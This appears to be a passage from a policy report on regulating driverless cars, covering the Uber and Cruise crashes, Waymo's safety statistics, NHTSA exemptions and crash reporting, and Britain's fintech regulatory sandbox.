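A disengagement occurs when the operator or the system itself switches off automated driving. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety. According to the NTSB, critics pointed out that a company could lower its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations, and that programming cars to hand over control at the first sign of trouble would raise it.

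By late January 2019 the California DMV had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator and one, to Waymo, for testing without an operator. It had issued none for public use.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Uber's software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat.

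The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It generally predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It also did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, even though Uber trained its operators to expect it.

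The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over during that second, but the car gave no warning. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

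The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for relying on one person's attention without doing enough to maintain it.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. In the fall of 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, before the crash, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones and fired nine of them.

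Uber's cars had traveled the route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. By the failure-free formula, completing those miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than about 500 times the human average. A regulator would have learned much more from examining the software's design and the company's supervision of its operators than from those miles.

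### How Arizona and other states responded

The NTSB listed the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona require an application explaining how a company would manage crash risks and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before testing began.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that safety would come first (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Uber had already stopped testing in every city. In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of an institute to research automated vehicles and help develop policy, but as of November 2019 another company could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature put much of the March 2018 order into law, according to the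 Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, issued guidance four months after the crash. State officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. For testing above 25 miles per hour, it called for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving its application. This suggests that a state can review safety plans without causing companies to leave.

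California's permit rules might not have prevented Herzberg's death. Uber had obtained a California permit in 2017, and after the crash it suspended operations in San Francisco, among other cities. California required trained operators who actively watched the road, but Uber's policies already required the same in Arizona. Uber enforced those policies poorly, which a permit application might not have revealed. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules improved safety, and it did not endorse either California's or Pennsylvania's approach as the best.

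### Cruise's expansion in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, received the first California permit to charge for rides without a driver. When paid service began in June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) limited Cruise to 30 cars on selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog.

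Six months later Cruise asked to serve the whole city at any hour. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) records 39 responses in support, some from organizations for blind and disabled people who hoped to travel more easily. San Francisco's transportation agencies and its disability office objected. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's, between late May and the end of 2022. Cruise cars had also blocked buses, obstructed a fire department vehicle heading to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

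CPUC staff decided that the city's objections were not valid grounds for a formal protest, because they reopened questions the commission had already settled or disputed its policy. Staff treated the filing as a comment instead. Their own review covered whether Cruise's application was complete and whether its plan for protecting passengers was reasonable. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for the technical performance of its cars. Evidence about how the cars behaved in traffic therefore had little bearing on the decision to allow more of them on the road.

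On August 10, 2023, the commission approved the expansion for both Cruise and Waymo by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The CPUC (2023) reported that Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed they could make the roads safer. San Francisco asked the commission to put both approvals on hold. Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and Cruise agreed.

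### The crash on October 2, 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, a human driver hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Because it did not detect that she was underneath, it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

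Cruise briefed several agencies the next day. By then, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings, according to a law firm's investigation for Cruise and GM that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The law firm reported that Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions about it. Poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly or in full, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

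The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account, stating that the video Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped and that the department learned what happened next from another agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13. The law firm could not determine which version Cruise had shown.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for public use, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the permit for driverless testing. The car in the crash had not been operating under the testing permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned that Cruise's test cars might behave the same way. Neither suspension had an end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could resume.

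The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that Cruise clearly misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. Cruise's first statement to journalists left out the dragging, and the company decided not to correct it after learning what had happened.

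Cruise later admitted to more than the law firm had found. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for giving federal regulators a false record with intent to impede or influence their investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, but its written reports from that day and from ten days after the crash omitted the dragging. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and report to prosecutors on a safety compliance program in exchange for a three-year deferral of prosecution.

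The fine was trivial for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it ended driverless service in the company's main market, and Cruise then paused driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Before the crash, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record contained almost no information about what they would do with a person trapped underneath. Engineers have to anticipate and test for such rare situations.

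### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, which Waymo calculates is 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table covers injury crashes of any severity, which are more common.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
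|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and exclude freeways. Because some neighborhoods are more dangerous than others, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, since the mileage total includes both drivers' miles.

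Police never hear about many minor injuries, so the researchers raise the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. They don't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes the 95% figure slightly conservative. Waymo's counts include every qualifying crash, regardless of who was at fault.

The 95% reduction is fairly robust, even though it depends on only three crashes. Chance could have made that number unusually low, but by a standard calculation the underlying number is probably no more than about nine, which would still be an 85% reduction. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would be about 90%. The overall reduction depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected under the benchmark. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the reduction in injury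 crashes is smaller but still large.

Waymo's researchers did most of this work and published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. They took the crash counts from reports that federal regulators require. Waymo publishes the data behind its calculations, so outsiders can repeat the analysis, although they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, also found that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, with 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. But Waymo took part in that study too. Quartz, summarizing a *Los Angeles Times* report from July 2026, says critics want more independent evaluations because so much of the evidence comes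 from Waymo or its partners.

The comparison has other limits. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo is safer than current human driving, but not that it is safer than a careful, sober person. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain the whole difference because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software, so they measure the current version's safety less precisely than the total suggests.

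### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's total has just reached 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's minimum for showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human average. At the end of June 2026, the total was less than 4 million miles short, and the fleet had been driving about that far every week.

But that minimum assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Nobody has suggested that the Waymo car caused the crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault. With one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach around spring 2027 at its recent pace. With two deaths, it requires about 578 million.

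The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few to tell whether a lower count reflected safer driving or chance. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it includes them in its serious-injury figures rather than reporting them separately.

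Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a low death rate for Waymo's cars more plausible, but the results come from the company's own simulation of crashes that humans caused. A driverless car might cause different ones.

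### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

During the 2025–26 school year, officials in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo changed its software, but the school district reported more violations afterward. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, and federal investigators opened inquiries.

Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, so these violations do not appear in the injury figures. In Austin, the cars had no serious-injury crashes in 21 million miles. A fleet can therefore have a low injury rate while still driving in a dangerous way that has not yet hurt anyone. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and without a comparable count per mile it is hard to tell whether Waymo is worse. But Waymo's cars share software, so the whole fleet can make the same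 mistake until engineers fix it.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, which is investigating, said the student reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NHTSA opened its own evaluation five days after the crash. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before hitting the child.

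### What the staged permits changed

California's permits initially limited how many people Cruise could put at risk. For more than a year, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission then let it charge across the whole city without requiring it to reach any particular crash rate. The stages slowed Cruise's expansion but did not make it depend on the operating record from the previous stage.

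The permits also gave the DMV a clear way to punish concealment. Misrepresenting safety information was itself a ground for suspension, so the DMV did not have to prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Arizona stopped Uber even faster, in eight days, without a permit system. More importantly, California's order required Cruise to correct specific failures before returning, while Arizona did not change its testing rules.

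Permits did not make Cruise honest, and Waymo's own engineering and caution probably explain its good safety record better than permits do. About 55% of Waymo's driverless miles were in California, but 34% were in Phoenix, under Arizona's much lighter rules, and its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both states. Some of the best evidence that driverless cars can be safe therefore comes from Arizona, which required less evidence in advance than California did. Arizona's openness also had a benefit for riders, since Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, well before California allowed it to charge for them.

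Arizona had no way to tell a careful company from a careless one before somebody died. California's process had a better chance of doing so, but it made little use of the cars' record on the road. When San Francisco objected to Cruise's expansion, it proposed that the California Public Utilities Commission set measures of readiness for driverless service and give the public at least 30 days to examine the data before each expansion.

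## Federal exemptions for cars without steering wheels

Uber's test car in Tempe, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and the cars in Waymo's fleet all had steering wheels and pedals, and none needed federal approval to drive themselves. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a company whose car meets every applicable standard can put it on the market without asking NHTSA first.

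Those standards cover equipment such as mirrors, brakes and windshields, but not how well software drives. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) explains that a manufacturer may add any feature to a compliant vehicle unless the result has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA had no standard for driving software and no reason to think Nuro's was unreasonably dangerous, so it concluded that "no barrier prevents including such a system on a vehicle".

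A company that leaves out the steering wheel and brake pedal will usually violate several standards, so it needs an exemption however good its software is. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Zoox needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not need.

NHTSA can still act on bad software after it causes trouble. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, sent driverless-car developers a letter telling them to stop their vehicles from obstructing police and other emergency workers, according to Carrier Management (2026). After that letter, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars over smoke.

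### How Part 555 works

NHTSA grants exemptions for commercial use under Part 555 of its regulations, on any of four legal grounds. Only companies that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year can claim economic hardship, and an exemption on that ground allows production for up to three years. An exemption on any of the other three grounds lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox applied on one of these, claiming that its vehicle is as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

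The applicant identifies each requirement its vehicle does not meet and explains how the vehicle differs from a compliant one. NHTSA sometimes requests more information first. It then publishes a notice, posts the application without any confidential material, and asks for public comment. After that, it publishes its decision and reasons. A company that NHTSA turns down can apply again with better evidence.

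| Vehicle | Applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GM's Cruise AV, a modified Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | GM withdrew in 2020 |
| Nuro's R2X delivery robot | October 2018 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020, after almost 16 months |
| GM's Cruise Origin, a purpose-built shuttle | February 2022 | GM withdrew after shelving the vehicle in 2024 |
| Zoox's robotaxi | August 2025 | NHTSA granted it in July 2026, after about 11 months |

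### Nuro's delivery robot

Nuro, a Californian company, designed the R2X, an electric vehicle that carried only groceries and other goods and could not exceed 25 miles per hour. That top speed made it a low-speed vehicle, a category NHTSA created in 1998 for the golf-cart-sized cars then appearing on public roads. Low-speed vehicles have to meet only one safety standard, which doesn't require a steering wheel but does require mirrors, a windshield made of approved material, and a backup camera whose image disappears soon after the driver shifts out of reverse. Nuro wanted an exemption from those three requirements.

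To decide whether the R2X would be as safe without this equipment, NHTSA compared two nearly identical versions of it, one compliant and one exempt. Nobody would ride in either version, and the same software would drive both. A windshield protects people inside a vehicle and mirrors help a human driver see, so neither would make the R2X safer. Mirrors might make it slightly more dangerous, because they stick out and could hit someone. Nuro had already used an earlier model, apparently a compliant version of the same vehicle, for deliveries in Arizona.

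This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the software. If Nuro's software had been terrible at detecting pedestrians, the exempt vehicle would still have passed, because a compliant version with the same software would have been equally dangerous. A test of equal safety that compares a vehicle with a compliant version of itself can't reveal the hazard that most worries the public about driverless cars.

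NHTSA considered the software when it decided, as a separate requirement, whether the exemption was in the public interest. It set reporting requirements and other terms that last for the life of each vehicle, and it can end the exemption if Nuro violates them. The main benefit it predicted in 2020 was that commercial use would help develop the technology, which might later make roads safer in other places too. This is the standard argument for granting exemptions early.

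The exemption, the first for a driverless vehicle under Part 555, allowed Nuro to build as many as 5,000 vehicles over two years. Nuro probably built a small fraction of that number, though the exact count is hard to establish. In 2024 it switched from running its own delivery vehicles to licensing its software to other companies. The exemption therefore added little to the operating record.

### General Motors' two petitions

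General Motors (GM) applied for an exemption before Nuro did. Its car was designed to carry passengers and had no steering wheel or pedals, and GM hoped to put it into service in 2019. NHTSA took more than a year to ask for public comment on the petition, and GM withdrew it in 2020 to concentrate on the Origin, a passenger shuttle.

GM's petition for the Origin was still pending when the Cruise crash of October 2023 led to the company's driverless cars coming off the road. In July 2024 GM shelved the Origin in favor of a new version of the Bolt. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said the change would avoid the regulatory uncertainty from the Origin's unusual design and make each vehicle cost much less. Less than five months later GM stopped funding robotaxis.

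NHTSA was slow and never ruled on either petition. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that manufacturers have long considered the exemption process a roadblock. They often treat this history as proof that it blocks good vehicles. But Cruise's troubles after the crash came much more from its driving software and its dealings with regulators than from Part 555, and it had been free to run Bolts with ordinary controls the whole time.

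### Zoox's dispute with NHTSA

Zoox at first maintained that it did not need an exemption. It certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards, and later told NHTSA that it had done so in good faith. Zoox argued that the standards could be ambiguous because NHTSA had already recognized that a car need not have a driver's seat or certain manual controls, and that NHTSA could settle the matter by issuing an interpretation.

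NHTSA maintained that the cars needed an exemption. Its engineers inspected two of them, and in December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations. In June 2025 Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption, which NHTSA granted on August 4 on the condition that Zoox remove or cover every label stating that the cars complied. NHTSA also closed its investigation. The demonstration exemption did not let Zoox charge fares, so 18 days after receiving it, Zoox applied for another exemption under Part 555.

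Zoox built its cars and put them on the road before negotiating with NHTSA, whereas an established carmaker might have waited for permission before building anything. NHTSA responded fairly mildly, perhaps because it had no evidence that the missing controls had hurt anyone.

### What Zoox had to show

Zoox supported its application with nine appendices, according to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026). The company described the car, explained why the design could not meet parts of eight standards, and set out what the driving software could do and how the fleet would operate. NHTSA then asked for more information about the design, the software and Zoox's operations. The public file also contains an owner's manual, an airbag label, a training document for emergency crews and a sheet on how rescuers should handle the car after a crash (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox asked NHTSA to keep some of its material confidential,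 so outsiders could read only redacted versions of it. The notice drew 120 comments (NHTSA, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2026).

NHTSA concluded that the robotaxi was as safe overall as an equivalent car that met the standards. This was harder to judge than Nuro's case, because the robotaxi carries people at up to 75 miles per hour and some of the waived provisions cover brakes and occupant protection in a crash. But engineers can test most of these things directly, for example by measuring how quickly a car stops without a brake pedal or how well an airbag protects someone who faces backward.

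They can't settle the quality of the driving in the same way. Morrison said in an interview published by Carrier Management that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but NHTSA still wanted to check that the software would drive properly. As with Nuro, NHTSA reached a firm conclusion about the equipment and left much of the software question to the conditions of the grant.

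Zoox's operating record was small at the time. The company told Funk that more than half a million people had ridden in its cars (*Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026), but that number doesn't measure how far the cars drove. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 105 cars would have to drive nonstop for more than a decade without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

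### The operational authorization

Zoox's "operational authorization" sets the current terms for running the cars, and NHTSA can replace it without reopening the exemption. Under its guidance, NHTSA issues the first authorization together with the exemption, so the company can start at once. The company can later ask to add locations, change a term or use a new capability. NHTSA discusses the conditions with the applicant beforehand and publishes each authorization in the docket.

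Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's review, and Carrier Management describe Zoox's main conditions:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and remote operators must work in the United States.
- The cars may not run in adverse weather or carry a child under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must publish maps of where the cars operate, and may not sell them to the public.
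- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases before or as it makes them, and report crashes and inappropriate stops, with crash data, video and police reports.
- Each month it must also report events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order every car to stop if it identifies an imminent danger.

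Besides crashes, companies must report dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone, such as drifting out of a lane. NHTSA will also receive information about software releases, which should help it identify which version was responsible. The agency says it wants the data partly to write a national standard.

The guidance doesn't specify how many miles a company must drive, or how low its crash rate must be, before NHTSA widens its authorization. NHTSA will decide case by case. That may be sensible for a fleet of 105 cars, whose crash rate would be too uncertain to show much about safety. But the system then depends on officials being willing to refuse a company that has already built a factory. Amazon hopes eventually to make as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times what the exemption allows.

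Zoox planned to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. The company still needed state and local approval wherever it wanted to charge.

### The federal order on crash reports

NHTSA's standing general order of June 2021 is the broadest federal requirement on driverless cars because it applies to those with and without steering wheels. It requires companies to report crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was running at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. It also covers driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's, that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

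At first, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or went to a hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle was towed away. Companies reported minor crashes involving automated driving systems once a month. Cruise's two misleading reports about the October 2023 crash were its one-day and ten-day reports.

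The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a serious crash and drops the ten-day update. Companies now have to report a minor crash of a driverless car only if it probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. For driver-assistance systems, they no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed.

Companies had complained about reporting trivial scrapes and filing the same crash more than once. The revision removed much of that work but kept the reports on deaths and serious injuries. The lost reports are mostly of minor crashes, which are frequent enough to reveal a change in driving quality early. A fall in reports after June 2025 also can't be taken as evidence of safer cars without adjusting for the new reporting threshold.

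### Attempts to raise the limit

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill, also called the SELF DRIVE Act, that would have raised the limit in stages from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000. It passed without a recorded vote but stalled in the Senate.

A new SELF DRIVE Act cleared a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026. It would set safety standards for driverless cars, override state laws on them and let manufacturers build cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Accounts differ over whether a proposed exemption limit of 90,000 vehicles a year is in this bill. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* attributes the limit to a separate draft by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, and says that draft would also let exemptions last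 five years. The table of contents of Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) lists sections on safety requirements, testing and the security of connected vehicles, but none on the exemption limit.

Manufacturers say that a single national framework would save lives and encourage investment. Briceno, reporting for Fox News, quotes Tesla's prediction of "significant growth in U.S. manufacturing" and Honda's support for one national standard. Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, argues that human error causes most crashes. Waymo's record suggests that software can avoid many of them, but Waymo's cars had steering wheels, so the record supports driverless cars in general more than it supports lifting this limit.

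All the Democrats on the subcommittee voted against the bill, which they considered a premature override of the states' authority over safety, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and consumer groups, has argued since the 2017 bill that NHTSA should set minimum standards for driving software before Congress allows mass exemptions. It has proposed a "vision test" to confirm that a car can detect and respond to its surroundings. TeslaMagz, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, reports that unions worry about drivers' wages and jobs and want retraining programs and close safety oversight of automated trucks. The unions' concern about jobs has nothing to do with whether the cars are safe, although Congress can reasonably consider it.

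The safety groups have the stronger case on timing. If Congress overrides state law before NHTSA has a standard for driving, a state like California could lose its power to suspend a company like Cruise while the federal government has little to replace it with.

By June 2026 the full committee had approved a broader car-safety bill with no major provisions on driverless vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). A separate House proposal for trucks and other commercial vehicles, BUILD America 250, made more bipartisan progress. It would require manufacturers to show in a safety case that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven one. That would test the software directly, which Part 555 does not. After the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson wrote that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. In December 2026 companies were still working under the 2,500-vehicle limit.

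### Whether the limit protected anyone

No driverless vehicle company seems to have come close to the limit of 2,500 vehicles. Nuro's production was small, GM built nothing under an exemption, and Zoox had about a hundred cars when it received its grant. The limit also did not apply to Uber's or Cruise's cars, which caused the best-known harm. It is therefore hard to argue that the limit has protected the public so far.

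Suppose each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year and a new model turns out to be twice as deadly as human drivers. At the 2013 death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 2,500 cars would cause between one and two extra deaths a year, and 90,000 cars would cause about 49. A regulator who makes a mistake under the 2,500-car limit has a good chance of discovering it while the harm is small, provided that the company reports honestly and someone reads the reports.

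There is also little evidence that the limit delayed safer cars. Companies could develop driving software in ordinary cars, and Waymo drove 271 million miles that way. The exemption process delayed a different kind of vehicle, with more room, seats that face each other and perhaps easier access for people in wheelchairs. Those benefits are real, but they mostly concern comfort, cost and access. NHTSA found that Zoox's car was at least as safe as a compliant one, which is all the law required. Slow decisions probably discouraged such vehicles more than the limit did, though a company planning a large factory would have had to worry about both.

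NHTSA may make the limit irrelevant without Congress. It has proposed or announced changes to most of the standards that block cars without manual controls. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency says that once these changes are complete, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". Morrison expects the first federal standards for driving software by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The $5 million research partnership meant to inform those standards will run for three years from 2026.

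If NHTSA finishes the equipment rules first, a company could build any number of cars without steering wheels and certify them itself. It would still be subject to recalls and the crash-reporting order, but not to the monthly reports, the weather limits or the power to stop the whole fleet, which all come from Zoox's exemption.

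## Financial technology sandboxes in Britain and the United States

The limit of 2,500 robotaxis a year restricts how many people Zoox could harm if NHTSA has misjudged its car. Financial regulators limit harm in a similar way through sandboxes, where a company tests a new payment app or lending service on a small number of customers before seeking permission to offer it more widely. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries.

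### From application to exit in Britain

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets out five conditions for entry. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The company must also be ready to test it and need the sandbox to do so. Earlier testing counts in an applicant's favor, but the FCA does not require an operating record.

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, an applicant should hear within three weeks whether it has passed the first check, and a panel of senior officials then takes two to three months to decide. Applicants cannot appeal. A successful company gets a case officer, who helps it design the test. The test normally lasts about six months, and the company must report its results within three months of finishing.

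Most start-ups also need a restricted authorization, which is a license to do only what the test plan describes, up to a set volume of business. After a successful test, the company can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

Every company must have an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. The FCA adds other safeguards to suit the product. One company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital in case too many homes failed to sell. Several companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. When companies tested automated financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked the software's recommendations.

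### How little law the British sandbox waives

The program is "not regulatory exempt", according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*. A company that carries out a regulated activity still needs authorization. The FCA can waive or modify one of its own rules if it is too difficult to follow during the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. If neither a waiver nor guidance is possible, the FCA can promise not to take disciplinary action during the test, but this does not limit what the company owes its customers.

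Some start-ups found even the reduced requirements too demanding. Several wanted to underwrite insurance themselves but could not meet the conditions for becoming an insurer. They could instead sell policies underwritten by an established insurer. Other companies could not get a bank account, a problem the sandbox could not solve.

The British sandbox is closer to a small, closely supervised license than to an exemption. If it works well, that is good evidence for supervising tests and limiting customer numbers, but much weaker evidence for lifting rules.

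### The FCA's own review

The FCA received 146 applications for its first two groups of companies and accepted 50, of which 41 ran tests. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) says that three-quarters of the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those were continuing toward a wider launch. At least 40% of the companies that finished had received investment during or after the test. About a third of the companies that tested in the first group significantly changed their business models because of what they learned.

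Some tests produced useful information about the products. One company used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. In another test, a large firm's customers who used a savings tool saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. That comparison is valuable because it measures what happened to customers.

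Most of the FCA's indicators of success measured things such as completed tests, product launches or investment. None counted complaints or customers' losses. The FCA said that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but this shows only that companies took the agreed precautions. The tests were also small and could easily have missed rare harms. The FCA considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about competition.

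The sandbox has become harder to enter. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that the regulator accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%) through 2023. In the year to March 2026, applications rose to 142 and the FCA accepted 14. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the most common reasons for refusal were that the applicant did not need the sandbox and that the product was not really new.

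### Funding before and after entry

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped companies raise money. Companies entered in five groups between 2016 and 2019. In each quarter, the researchers compared companies that had already entered with those that would enter later. Comparing participants with other companies could be misleading, because the FCA selects applicants it finds promising. The main sample contained 56 young companies.

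On average, a company had a 6.1% chance of raising money in any quarter. Entering the sandbox increased that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The study also found that entry increased the amount raised by about 15%, or an estimated $700,000 for an average deal. A comparison of 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that never entered gave almost the same result.

The earlier and later groups had followed similar funding trends before entry, which makes the comparison more convincing. But a company might apply to the sandbox just as its product becomes ready to launch, when it would be looking for investors anyway. The design can't fully separate the effect of being ready to launch from the effect of entering the sandbox.

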